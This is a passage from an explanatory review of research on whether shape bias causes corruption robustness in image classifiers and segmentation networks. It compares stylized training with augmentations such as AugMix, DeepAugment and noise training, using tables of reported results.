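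The robustness score is the average mIoU on corrupted images divided by the mIoU on the originals. The corruptions came from the 2018 distortion tests, without the eidolon distortions, rather than from ImageNet-C. The main gains were in absolute mIoU as well as in the robustness score. The ordinary CNN's mIoU fell from 74.4 on the originals to about 20 on corrupted images, a score of 27%, while the best stylized CNN's fell from 63.4 to about 34, a score of 54%.

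Heinert and colleagues had already found that shape bias and robustness are correlated across 23 existing segmentation networks. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, reached 0.81 on the Cityscapes dataset and 0.75 on ADE20k, though it was lower with other shuffle settings. Network design could explain much of this correlation, since the transformers tended to score higher on both measures. Hamscher and colleagues kept the design fixed and changed only the training images, so their experiment is a better test of the cause.

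#### Results for the CNN

Hamscher and colleagues give four robustness scores as numbers and plot the rest, so the table describes the others in words.

| Training images | CNN: shape bias | CNN: clean mIoU | CNN: robustness | SegFormer: shape bias | SegFormer: clean mIoU | SegFormer: robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.48 | 74.4 | 27.1 | 0.65 | 67.8 | 32.5 |
| 1 style | 0.77 | 59.9 | near original | 0.81 | 59.2 | near the highest |
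| 4 cells | 0.79 | 63.1 | above 1 style | 0.81 | 58.1 | 57.8 (highest) |
| 8 cells | 0.78 | 63.2 | above 4 cells | 0.79 | 57.7 | lower |
| 16 cells | 0.79 | 63.4 | 53.9 (highest) | 0.78 | 56.7 | lower |
| 16 cells, 75% stylized | 0.68 | 66.2 | above 4 cells | – | – | – |
| 16 cells, 50% stylized | 0.66 | 71.1 | above original | – | – | – |
| 16 cells, 25% stylized | 0.61 | 71.9 | above original | – | – | – |

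In the CNN, robustness did not rise in step with shape bias. Training with one style per image raised shape bias from 0.48 to 0.77, nearly all of the increase that any stylization achieved, but barely changed robustness. Going from one style to sixteen roughly doubled robustness but raised shape bias by only 0.02. Raw scores on smoothed images showed a similar mismatch, rising by 13 points with the first style, when robustness barely changed, and by another 8.5 points with sixteen.

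Partial stylization further separates robustness from shape bias. With 16 cells and three quarters of them stylized, the CNN had a shape bias of 0.68 but was more robust than the 4-cell network, which had a shape bias of 0.79. With only a quarter of the cells stylized, the CNN had a shape bias of 0.61 and was still more robust than the ordinary CNN, while losing just 2.5 points of clean mIoU. On uniform noise, the partly stylized networks did about as well as the fully stylized ones, but they gained nothing on blur.

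These results favour the augmentation explanation, with two qualifications. First, the one-style CNN did improve on phase noise, and its unusual sensitivity to low contrast may have lowered its overall score. Second, adding cells changes more than the variety of styles within an image. Hamscher and colleagues stylized the 2,975 training images once, before training, and each network saw them about 160 times. One style per image gives at most 2,975 image-style pairs, while 16 cells per image give 47,600 stylized regions. The one-style CNN may therefore have seen too few styles. Drawing new styles on every pass would show whether it needs several in the same image. More cells also add more false edges, which could teach a network to disregard irrelevant contours. Cutting images into cells and stylizing every cell with the same painting would help isolate that effect.

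#### Results for SegFormer

SegFormer behaved differently. Its shape bias was highest with one or four styles, at 0.81, and fell to 0.78 with sixteen. Its robustness was also highest with one or four styles and fell with sixteen, even though the styles were more varied. This is the study's best evidence for the shape explanation, and it shows that more styles do not always make a network more robust.

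This is still fairly weak evidence. The difference in shape bias is only 0.03, and in the CNN a change of similar size accompanied a doubling of robustness. SegFormer also performed worse overall as the number of cells increased. From one style to sixteen, its mIoU fell from 59.2 to 56.7 on original images and from 43.5 to 39.0 on smoothed ones. Heavily divided images may have been harder for this network to learn from, perhaps because self-attention combines information from regions whose styles no longer match. This difficulty could have lowered both shape bias and robustness without either causing the other.

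Defenders of the augmentation explanation could say that 16 styles take the images too far from natural ones, which Mummadi and colleagues expected to be harmful, but the same images gave the CNN its best result. Unless defenders can predict how much variety is too much for a given network, they are explaining the outcome only after the fact. Testing SegFormer with 16 partly stylized cells would help, because those images have several styles but keep more natural content.

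SegFormer's reported baseline robustness score of 32.54 is slightly uncertain. It is identical to the model's mIoU on smoothed images, so one of the two figures may be a copying error. If the baseline score is wrong, the size of the gain from stylization would change, but the comparison between different numbers of cells would not.

Hamscher and colleagues conclude that shape bias correlates with corruption robustness for stylized models, which describes SegFormer reasonably well but not the CNN. They also trained both designs on the smoothed images without style transfer. The resulting networks had the highest shape bias of all, from 0.82 to 0.86, yet the CNN gained little robustness and SegFormer gained only a moderate amount. Their shape-bias scores are high partly because they had trained on smoothed images, which make up half of the test. Still, this result also suggests that a high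 shape-bias score does not by itself bring robustness.

Hamscher and colleagues tested corruptions only on Cityscapes, where robustness rose with the number of cells. Testing them on PASCAL Context as well, which has more varied indoor and outdoor scenes, could have helped separate the two explanations within the same design. On PASCAL Context, the CNN's shape bias fell as the number of cells increased, because its score on shuffled images rose along with its score on smoothed ones. If robustness had also risen there, it would have increased with style variety while shape bias decreased.

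## Robustness from augmentations that do not target shape

If stylized training works by varying the appearance of the training images, other ways of varying appearance should also make networks more robust. Several do, and some work much better than stylization. SIN+IN training lowers a ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 69.3, while combining the augmentations AugMix and DeepAugment lowers it to 53.6. Both were designed to improve robustness in general, not to make networks use shape.

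Large gains in robustness therefore do not require stylized images. But the other augmentations may still have increased shape bias, because any augmentation that damages texture could make a network rely more on shape, even if it was not designed to.

### How AugMix alters an image

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, combined simple operations such as rotating, shifting and posterizing an image (posterizing reduces the number of colour levels). Their method makes each altered copy in four steps:

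1. Choose one to three operations at random, with random strengths, and apply them to the photograph one after another.
2. Start again from the original photograph until there are three altered versions.
3. Average the three versions pixel by pixel, with random weights.
4. Blend the average with the original photograph in a random proportion.

If *x* is the photograph, the weights *w* add up to 1 and *m* lies between 0 and 1, the result is

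$$x_{\text{AugMix}}=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x)$$

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.5 and the three chains change it to 0.2, 0.8 and 0.6. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 0.46. If *m* is 0.4, the final value is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.46, or about 0.48.

A long chain of operations can make a picture unrecognizable. AugMix uses averaging and blending to keep the picture close to the original, and random choices to keep the copies varied. Mummadi and colleagues later hypothesized that robustness needs this balance between similarity and variety. AugMix also uses a consistency loss, and Umakantha and colleagues later paired a loss of this kind with StyleAug.

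Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues tested the parts of AugMix separately on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the ImageNet-C corruptions to small images in 10 classes. Random chains alone cut the error from 26.9% to 17.0%. Adding mixing reduced it to 13.1%, and adding the consistency loss as well reduced it to 11.2%. On ImageNet-C, random operations without mixing or the consistency loss lowered mCE only from 80.6 to 76.1, while full AugMix lowered it to 68.4.

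### How DeepAugment alters an image

In *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues altered images with DeepAugment, which passes a photograph through a network that outputs an image and disrupts the network's computation along the way. They used two networks, CAE, which compresses and reconstructs images, and EDSR, which increases their resolution. DeepAugment can, for example, set some weights to zero, reverse their signs or apply an arbitrary function to the feature maps of a randomly chosen layer. The output still shows the same object, but with distortions that vary from image to image.

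Each network distorts every ImageNet photograph, and the classifier trains on the originals and both sets of distorted copies. The mCE was 64.0 with EDSR alone, 67.0 with CAE alone, and 60.4 with both, although using both also gave the classifier more images to learn from.

DeepAugment is the method in this section most similar to stylization. Like AdaIN, it alters an image's features inside a network and turns the result back into a picture, but its alterations are arbitrary, whereas AdaIN's come from the statistics of a painting. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues also replaced DeepAugment's two networks with untrained, randomly weighted ones. The error on ImageNet-R's artistic renditions was 57.6% with the untrained networks and 57.8% with the original ones. Useful distortions evidently don't have to come from art or from a trained network.

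### Training on Gaussian and adversarial noise

In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 further, adding noise to half the images in each batch. For Gaussian noise, they added a random number to every pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so they set any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1.

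Rusak and colleagues found that training on noise also helps with other corruptions, and that noise with a σ of about 0.5 worked best. Earlier research had found no benefit for other corruptions, but Rusak and colleagues point out that those networks had trained on far stronger noise.

They also trained a second network, the generator, to produce whatever noise misled the classifier most. The two networks have opposite goals:

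$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[L\big(f_\theta(\text{clip}(x+\delta_\phi)),\,y\big)\big]$$

Here *f* is the classifier with weights θ, δ is the noise from a generator with weights φ, and *L* is the classification loss for the correct label *y*. Training adjusts φ to raise the loss and θ to lower it. The total size of the noise is fixed, so the generator cannot raise the loss just by making the noise stronger. In each batch, half the images stay clean, 30% get noise from the current generator, and 20% get noise from earlier generators so that the classifier stays robust to that noise too.

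The first version of the generator treats each pixel separately. A second version lets neighbouring pixels influence one another, and its noise contains small clumps. Training on this noise improved accuracy on the snow corruption, which Rusak and colleagues attribute to the clumps' resemblance to snow.

### ImageNet-C scores compared with stylization

*The Many Faces of Robustness* reports results for every corruption, with the same ResNet-50 baseline as the 2018 experiment. The table shows their averages by corruption type. All figures except clean error are relative to AlexNet's error, and lower is always better.

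| Training | Clean error | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9 | 81.7 | 80.5 | 69.0 | 77.5 | 76.7 |
| Speckle noise | 24.2 | 51.0 | 77.5 | 67.5 | 73.3 | 68.3 |
| SIN+IN | 25.4 | 67.0 | 75.3 | 65.5 | 69.0 | 69.3 |
| AugMix | 22.5 | 67.0 | 66.5 | 64.0 | 64.3 | 65.3 |
| DeepAugment | 23.3 | 48.7 | 68.3 | 58.3 | 63.0 | 60.4 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2 | 45.0 | 56.3 | 55.3 | 55.8 | 53.6 |

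Training with speckle noise, which multiplies each pixel by a random factor, gives a slightly better mCE than stylization. But most of the gain comes from the three noise corruptions, which resemble speckle noise. On the other 12 corruptions, it lowers the average error by 3 points, while stylization lowers it by 6. AugMix matches stylization on noise, even though it adds no noise to its training images, and does 9 points better on blur. DeepAugment beats stylization on every type of corruption.

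Rusak and colleagues report plain accuracy on ImageNet-C, with and without the noise corruptions. Accuracy without them is the fairer measure for networks trained on noise.

| Training | Clean accuracy | All corruptions | Without noise corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| SIN+IN | 74.6% | 45.2% | 46.6% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 50.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
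| Adversarial noise, separate pixels | 76.0% | 51.1% | 47.7% |
| Adversarial noise, neighbouring pixels | 76.1% | 50.4% | 47.0% |
| Adversarial noise, neighbouring pixels, with SIN | 74.1% | 52.6% | 50.6% |

Training with Gaussian noise improves robustness to blur, weather and digital corruptions about as much as stylization does, even though these corruptions are not noise. The original argument for shape bias rested partly on the fact that training on one kind of image improved robustness to many kinds of corruption. These results weaken that argument, because Gaussian noise is a simple alteration with no obvious connection to shape and also gives a broad improvement.

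These three papers do not report shape bias on cue-conflict images in their main comparisons, so it may have risen. Heavy noise hides fine texture, which could make a network rely more on outlines. In Umakantha and colleagues' ResNet-50 results, AugMix beat StyleAug on corrupted images despite a lower shape bias. This is evidence that the most robust network need not be the most shape-biased one, but it does not show that AugMix leaves shape bias unchanged.

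Li and colleagues provide a less direct measure for the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix. A ResNet-50 trained with both classified 21.2% of Stylized-ImageNet correctly, compared with 7.4% for an ordinary ResNet-50. It even outperformed their own mixed-label network, which had trained on stylized images. This result is consistent with the cautious version of the shape explanation. It is also consistent with the augmentation explanation, since a network trained on many strange distortions should classify stylized images better too.

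### Combining stylization with other augmentations

If stylization and AugMix improved robustness in the same way, one might expect little benefit from using both. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues tried the combination, using half-strength stylization and training their networks from scratch. Their baseline differs from the one in the earlier table, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Here are their results, again averaged by type of corruption:

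| Training | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.3 | 84.0 | 76.8 | 81.8 | 80.6 |
| SIN+IN | 69.7 | 79.8 | 70.8 | 72.5 | 73.3 |
| AugMix | 66.0 | 70.5 | 68.0 | 68.8 | 68.4 |
| AugMix and SIN+IN | 61.3 | 70.3 | 64.0 | 63.3 | 64.9 |

Stylization alone lowers mCE by 7.3 points, and AugMix alone lowers it by 12.2. Together they lower it by 15.7 points, about four fifths of the sum of their separate reductions. Adding stylization to AugMix helps with noise, weather and digital corruptions but leaves the average error on blur almost unchanged. On zoom blur, it raises the error from 66 to 72.

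Adding stylized images to training with neighbouring-pixel adversarial noise raises accuracy from 47.0% to 50.6% on corruptions other than noise. On noise corruptions, the averages imply that accuracy falls from about 64% to 61%. Part of that fall may be because the combined training put adversarial noise on slightly fewer images.

DeepAugment shows that two versions of one method can have partly additive benefits, so partial additivity does not establish that two mechanisms are at work. Its EDSR and CAE versions work in the same way and differ only in which network they disrupt. They lower mCE by 12.7 and 9.7 points separately and by 16.3 points together, which is 73% of the sum of the separate reductions. That is not far below the 80% for stylization and AugMix.

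These scores measure how many images are corrected, not why. Suppose one method corrects 20 of a network's mistakes and another corrects 15. Together they will correct 35 if the mistakes are all different, but only 20 if the second method's corrections are among the first's. Two unrelated mechanisms could correct the same easy images and look redundant, while applying one mechanism more strongly could correct new images and look additive. The breakdown by corruption is more informative, because it shows where each method still adds to the other. Measuring the shape bias of all four networks would be better still, because it would show whether stylization raised shape bias further once AugMix was in use.

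### Stylizing synthetic images

Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) tested stylization in more combinations in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*. They trained models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which contain small images in 10, 100 and 200 classes respectively, and added images generated by a diffusion model. They used AdaIN to give some of the original and some of the synthetic images styles from 1,000 paintings, pairing images with different paintings throughout training.

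The third ingredient was TrivialAugment, which alters images with randomly chosen simple operations like those in AugMix. The table gives a Wide ResNet's accuracy on corrupted images for every combination. A Wide ResNet is a CNN with more filters per layer than an ordinary ResNet.

| Stylization | TrivialAugment | CIFAR-100-C, no synthetic images | CIFAR-100-C, with synthetic images | TinyImageNet-C, no synthetic images | TinyImageNet-C, with synthetic images |
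|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 48.8% | 52.0% | 24.6% | 33.7% |
| Yes | No | 62.3% | 63.7% | 34.8% | 39.2% |
| No | Yes | 65.9% | 67.1% | 39.4% | 45.6% |
| Yes | Yes | 70.1% | 71.6% | 44.4% | 48.0% |

Stylization helps in every case, but less when TrivialAugment is already in use. Without synthetic images, it adds 13 points on CIFAR-100-C by itself and 4 on top of TrivialAugment. It probably still helps there because TrivialAugment moves, warps or recolours the whole image, while stylization replaces local patterns. On original photographs, applying both to the same image worked better than applying one or the other.

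Siedel and colleagues suggest that stylization hides the unrealistic textures in synthetic images, so that the network learns from their realistic shapes. As support, they cite a search over settings in which the best results usually came from stylizing a larger share of the synthetic images than of the originals. But they do not measure shape bias in their main results, and their ablations give the idea little support. If stylization repaired a flaw specific to synthetic images, it should help more when they are present. In the runs without TrivialAugment, stylization helps less when they are present, adding 11.7 points rather than 13.4 on CIFAR-100-C and 5.5 rather than 10.2 on TinyImageNet-C.

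Their best networks reached 93.54% on CIFAR-10-C and 74.9% on CIFAR-100-C. On TinyImageNet-C, they reached 50.86% according to the abstract and 50.15% according to the results table. These networks trained for 600 epochs, and the two CIFAR networks also used noise and random erasing, which blanks out parts of an image. NoisyMix, the previous leading method, scored 92.8%, 72.8% and 41.3% on the same three benchmarks with equally long training. The lead over NoisyMix comes from the full training recipe, and stylization is only one part of that recipe.

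Adding both Mixup and CutMix to the recipe lowered accuracy by 0.5 points on CIFAR-10-C, 2.5 on CIFAR-100-C and 2.7 on TinyImageNet-C. Adding AugMix's consistency loss made little difference on the CIFAR datasets but lowered accuracy by 2.9 points on TinyImageNet-C. Siedel and colleagues do not establish why, but they observed that their augmentation almost eliminated overfitting and that longer training helped. Training may already have been hard enough that these additions left the network undertrained.

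Stylization itself may not be the problem, because these tests added each method to the whole recipe. Li and colleagues found that stylized images still improved robustness on ImageNet when added to CutMix. Whether two augmentations combine well seems to depend on the dataset, the length of training and the rest of the recipe.

### CutMix with MoEx varies images without improving robustness

The augmentation explanation is testable only if it specifies which kinds of variety in the training images improve robustness to corruptions. Li and colleagues report a counterexample to the idea that any variety will do, a ResNet-50 trained with CutMix and with MoEx, which mixes information from two images inside the network. The combination raised clean accuracy from 76.4% to 79.0% but left mCE almost unchanged, at 74.8 compared with 75.0 for the ordinary network. Accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet fell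 from 7.4% to 5.0%.

These augmentations raised the network's accuracy from 2.0% to 8.0% on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult natural photographs, and from 17.1% to 41.0% on images altered by an adversary. However, they did not make it more robust to common corruptions.

CutMix on its own has the same weakness. In tests by Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, the average error of four networks on CIFAR-10-C was 29.0% with standard training, 30.3% with CutMix and 12.5% with AugMix. CutMix varies which objects appear together and how much of each is visible, but every pasted piece keeps its natural colours, sharpness and texture, so the network never has to recognize an object whose surface has been altered.

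Only some kinds of variety in training images improve robustness, and defenders of the augmentation explanation need to specify which. Otherwise, they could call any successful augmentation the right kind after seeing the results.

### Similarity between training images and corruptions

In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun and colleagues (2021) proposed that an augmentation helps with corruptions that resemble it. They represented augmentations and corruptions as points in a common feature space, where transformations with similar visual effects lie close together. Their Minimal Sample Distance is the distance between a corruption and the closest examples of an augmentation. Networks tended to do better on a corruption when this distance was smaller.

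They then tested recent augmentations on new corruptions, chosen to look different from those in ImageNet-C, and robustness fell significantly. Some of the progress on ImageNet-C may therefore come from augmentations that resemble its corruptions. Leaving the benchmark's own operations out of training does not fully prevent this resemblance. AugMix excludes them, but Rusak and colleagues note that posterizing, which AugMix uses, looks much like JPEG compression, which is one of the benchmark's corruptions.

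Siedel and colleagues tested their networks on the standard corruptions and the dissimilar ones. On CIFAR-100, adding noise to training with random erasing raised accuracy by 13.6 points on the standard corruptions but only 3.6 on the dissimilar ones, even though the training noise differed from the test noise. On TinyImageNet, noise added only about 1 point on either set. Their full recipe with stylization improved on the CIFAR-100 baseline by 23 points on the standard corruptions and 15 on the dissimilar ones. Similarity between the training augmentations and the test corruptions seems to explain a sizeable part of these gains, but far from all of them.

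It could also explain why stylization helps more with noise than with blur. Stylized images have altered contrast and unfamiliar fine patterns, so they look more like noisy or contrast-shifted photographs than like blurred ones. But this is a judgement by eye, made with the results already known. A proper test would be to calculate the distance from stylized images to each corruption and check whether it predicts the size of each gain.

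*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) proposes a different criterion: how many altered images lie close to the originals. It found that AugMix produces many such images and makes networks much more robust, while a style augmentation produces none and brings no gain. The style result is hard to reconcile with the rest of the evidence on stylization. Siedel and colleagues gained 10 points on TinyImageNet-C from stylization alone, and SIN+IN training clearly improves ImageNet-C scores. Staying close to the originals may help but does not seem necessary, at least when the training set also includes ordinary photographs.

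### Frequency content

Another proposal concerns frequency. Any image is a sum of regular wave patterns. Broad, low-frequency waves carry large areas of light and dark, and fine, high-frequency waves carry sharp edges, surface detail and grain. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Lopes and colleagues, 2019) linked the frequencies present in common corruptions to the robustness of differently trained networks.

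Their test adds a single wave pattern to every test image, records the error rate, and repeats this for each frequency. When Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues applied it to CIFAR-10, an ordinary network was robust to low-frequency patterns, but its error exceeded 80% on high-frequency ones. The AugMix network was also robust to low frequencies, and was much more robust than the ordinary network to middle and high ones.

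This fits the idea that stylized images make a network more robust to noise by training it to give fine patterns less weight.

Blur is a problem for this account. If a network had stopped using fine detail, removing that detail should not matter much, yet the SIN network did worse than the IN network on most blurred images. Training on speckle noise also helped much less with blur than with noise. It lowered the average relative error from 81.7 to 51.0 on noise, but only from 80.5 to 77.5 on blur. Evidently, a network that tolerates added fine detail can still need the detail in the original image. It may ignore random grain but depend on sharp contours, as Geirhos and colleagues suspected of their SIN network. With that distinction, the frequency account fits the results for both noise and blur, but it no longer predicts the blur results from the training images alone.

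In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found that the frequencies to which a network is most sensitive depend on its dataset, training method and design. They also changed these sensitivities directly by adding a term to the training loss, which improved accuracy on robustness tests. Frequency sensitivity therefore probably affects robustness rather than only resulting from it. Measuring it in the SIN, SIN+IN and IN networks would show whether stylization changes it in the expected way.

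Neither account relies on shape, and both can be true, since two images may look similar partly because they contain similar frequencies. Shape could still play a role. A network that gives less weight to fine texture may give more to outlines, and its shape bias would then rise along with its robustness to noise.

### The texture-bias hypothesis in *The Many Faces of Robustness*

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues examined the hypothesis that relying on texture makes CNNs less robust. They tested networks on ImageNet-C and several kinds of natural change, and concluded that the hypothesis is partly right. Their main evidence is from ImageNet-R, whose renditions keep an object's identity but change its texture. Ordinary networks did badly on it, and augmentations that distort texture helped.

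| Training | ImageNet-R error | Real blurry photographs, error | Shopfronts in France, error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.9% | 58.7% | 56.7% |
| SIN+IN | 58.5% | 56.7% | 59.3% |
| AugMix | 58.9% | 54.4% | 55.4% |
| DeepAugment | 57.8% | 54.2% | 59.1% |

The augmentations also helped with real blurry photographs, so they don't only help with simulated corruptions. The last column is for networks trained to identify types of business from North American street photographs. Their error was about 27% on new photographs from the same region and roughly twice that on photographs from France, where buildings and shop signs look different. None of the augmentations helped much with the French photographs, and two increased the error. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues concluded that "there is more to robustness than texture bias alone".

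They infer reduced texture bias from better performance and do not measure it on cue-conflict images. The renditions differ from photographs in colour, line and level of detail as well as texture, so a network could improve on them without preferring shape to texture. The evidence supports the claim that dependence on natural texture is harmful when texture changes, but gives less support to the claim that a preference for shape makes a network robust.

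The scores also suggest that robustness to corruptions depends on more than reduced reliance on texture. SIN+IN training, AugMix and DeepAugment differ by only 1.1 points on ImageNet-R, but their mCEs are 69.3, 65.3 and 60.4. If reduced reliance on texture explains why they do almost equally well on renditions, it cannot also explain why DeepAugment does much better on corrupted photographs.

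## Ordinary augmentations that change shape bias

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 36.1% by adding colour distortion, blur and noise to its training images, without any style transfer. Ordinary augmentation can therefore increase shape bias. If it also improves robustness through a separate mechanism, shape bias and robustness will rise together even if neither causes the other.

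*Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila, 2024) tested 39 augmentations and found that accuracy on one large group of distorted images fell as shape bias rose. Gavrikov and Keuper compared 48 ResNet-50s and found that a few became much more robust with little or no increase in shape bias.

### Colour distortion, blur, noise and cropping

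Hermann and colleagues suspected that ImageNet photographs vary too little in appearance, since most show well-lit scenes. They trained a ResNet-50 for 90 epochs with each of six augmentations, altering about half of the images, then tested it on cue-conflict images.

| Augmentation | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the usual cropping and mirroring | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
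| Rotation by quarter turns | 10.8% | 45.1% | 19.4% | 75.7% |
| Cutout (blanking out part of the image) | 12.3% | 45.2% | 21.4% | 76.9% |
| Sobel filtering (extracting edges) | 12.8% | 38.9% | 24.8% | 71.2% |
| Gaussian blur | 14.1% | 41.7% | 25.2% | 75.8% |
| Colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 75.6% |

Rotation and cutout, which leave visible surfaces unchanged, had little effect on shape bias. Noise, which disrupts fine texture, had the largest effect. Sobel filtering raised shape bias mainly by reducing texture answers, since shape answers increased by only about 1 point.

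Random cropping, by contrast, lowers shape bias. Standard ImageNet training cuts out a random piece covering between 8% and 100% of the picture and enlarges it. A small piece of a cat may show plenty of fur but no outline, which makes texture the more dependable cue. When Hermann and colleagues used a fixed central crop instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, though its clean accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%. Shape bias also rose in the three other CNNs they tested.

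These effects add up. Colour distortion, blur and noise together gave a shape bias of 36.1%, and requiring each crop to cover at least 64% of the image raised it to 48.7%. Altering three quarters of the images and training for three times as long raised it to 62.2%. Over these changes, accuracy on clean images dropped to 71.1%, while accuracy on sketches rose from 22.4% to 30.5%.

Stronger noise can raise shape bias even more. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reports that ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 21% to 78% when both its training and test images contained the kind of noise used to train diffusion models. Gavrikov and Keuper measured 51% for a noise-trained network on test images without added noise, so some of the rise to 78% probably came from noise hiding the texture in the test images.

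### Shape information that decisions do not use

An augmentation may raise shape bias without teaching a network to detect shapes. Hermann and colleagues took networks trained on ordinary photographs, froze them, and trained a linear classifier on the features in their later layers. The classifier had to name either the shape or the texture of a cue-conflict image, and chance accuracy was 6.25%.

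The classifier identified 77.9% of shapes and 65.6% of textures using features from AlexNet's last convolutional layer. It identified 66.2% of shapes and 80.9% of textures using ResNet-50's features, taken just before the network averages them over the image. The same ResNet-50's own answers matched the shape on only 15.7% of cue-conflict images.

The 66.2% and 15.7% figures are not directly comparable, because the linear classifier was trained on cue-conflict images and the network was not. Still, the features carry more shape information than the network's decisions reflect, which supports the conclusion Mummadi and colleagues drew from retuning normalization layers.

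### One augmentation scheme, two effects

Hermann and colleagues did not report corruption accuracy for these networks, so their experiments cover only half of the common-cause argument. Evidence for the other half comes from research on SimCLR, a method that trains a network without labels by teaching it to match differently cropped, colour-distorted and blurred copies of the same photograph.

Hermann and colleagues found a shape bias of 37.0% for a SimCLR network, which is trained without labels. An ordinary network trained with labels had a shape bias of 21.9%, and one trained with labels and SimCLR's augmentations had 40.4%. The increase therefore seems to come from the augmentations rather than the lack of labels. The two networks trained with labels had nearly the same accuracy on clean images, at 75.8% and 76.3%.

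Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, found the same pattern for robustness. SimCLR networks did much better than other networks trained without labels on images with uniform noise, low contrast or only fine detail. Networks trained with labels and matching augmentations, supplied by Hermann and her collaborators, did just as well. The same augmentation scheme raised both shape bias and robustness to several distortions. Its colour distortion may have directly helped with low contrast, but the training images contained no added noise.

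As with stylized training, both explanations fit this pattern, so the informative cases are augmentations that change one outcome without the other.

### Thirty-nine augmentations compared

Golpayegani and colleagues looked for a general relationship by training one ResNet-50 with each of 39 augmentations, plus a baseline without any. They trained each network for 40 epochs on 100 ImageNet classes. The augmentations included blur, noise, weather effects, occlusion, and changes of colour, lighting and geometry.

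They tested on the 17 datasets that Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues had assembled, divided into two groups. The style group contains sketches, edge-filtered images, silhouettes, stylized images and cue-conflict images. The other 12 datasets form the noise group, though it also includes blurred, rotated and false-colour images. The noise group overlaps with the common corruptions in ImageNet-C but is not a substitute for them.

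The table gives the baseline and the augmentations for which Golpayegani and colleagues report exact scores. The overall figure is an average weighted by the number of datasets in each group.

| Augmentation | Clean accuracy | Noise group | Style group | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.06 | 42.99 | 28.92 | 38.85 |
| Grid distortion, resized | 94.92 | 48.67 | 29.33 | 42.98 |
| Horizontal shift | 92.18 | 46.80 | 33.19 | 42.79 |
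| Central zoom | 91.01 | 47.16 | 31.66 | 42.60 |
| Grid distortion, edges repeated | 93.75 | 47.47 | 30.11 | 42.30 |
| Rotation | 93.75 | 46.27 | 30.74 | 41.70 |
| Vertical shift | 92.57 | 44.44 | 32.64 | 40.96 |

Darkening the images ranked first overall, though its score appears only as a bar in a chart, without an exact value. Some augmentations scored below the baseline, including elastic distortion, which makes an image wavy and scored 3.5 points lower.

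Golpayegani and colleagues fitted a curve relating accuracy to shape bias for each group of test sets. As shape bias rose, accuracy fell on the noise group but usually rose on the style group. They concluded that raising shape bias does not in itself make a network more robust, and advised researchers to improve robustness directly.

### Weaknesses in the shape-bias trend

The rise on the style group is partly expected, because one of the group's five datasets consists of the cue-conflict images used to calculate shape bias. An answer on these images counts as correct when it matches the shape. If the five datasets have equal weight, a network that gives shape answers on an extra 10% of cue-conflict images and otherwise stays the same gains 2 points on its style score, about half of the largest gain in the table. The other four datasets also remove or replace natural texture, which favours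 networks that can use shape.

The fall on the noise group does not have this problem, and it is the more important result. It is evidence that shape bias is a poor guide to choosing an augmentation. It does not rule out that shape bias improves accuracy, because the augmentations differ in many other ways. For example, an augmentation could add 2 points of accuracy by raising shape bias but lose 4 points by removing useful detail. The network would then be 2 points less accurate, even though the shape bias had helped. Across many such augmentations, accuracy would fall as shape bias rose.

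The curve is also a rough summary of the points. Golpayegani and colleagues fitted a second-degree polynomial, which is smooth however widely the points scatter, and they do not report how closely it fits.

They also don't report repeated training runs or error bars. This matters because Kalischek, Caye Daudt and colleagues (2022) found in *BiasBed* that results on stylized, cue-conflict and similar images differed widely between runs of the same method. They trained ten networks per method and tested them after every epoch. Accuracy varied so much, even between checkpoints of one run with similar validation scores, that a different rule for choosing the final checkpoint could reverse the ranking of two methods. Horizontal shift's 0.2-point lead over central zoom is therefore unlikely to be meaningful. A trend across 39 networks is more reliable than a single comparison, but repeated runs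 would show how much of it is noise.

Another weakness of the comparison with the baseline is that each augmented training set was twice the size of the original, so the augmented networks saw twice as many images over 40 epochs. Resized grid distortion improved accuracy by 5.7 points on the noise group and by 5.9 points on clean images. Longer training may explain part of both gains, and a baseline trained on two copies of each photograph would have tested this. The trend among the augmented networks is more reliable because their training sets were all the same size.

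### Forty-eight ResNet-50s

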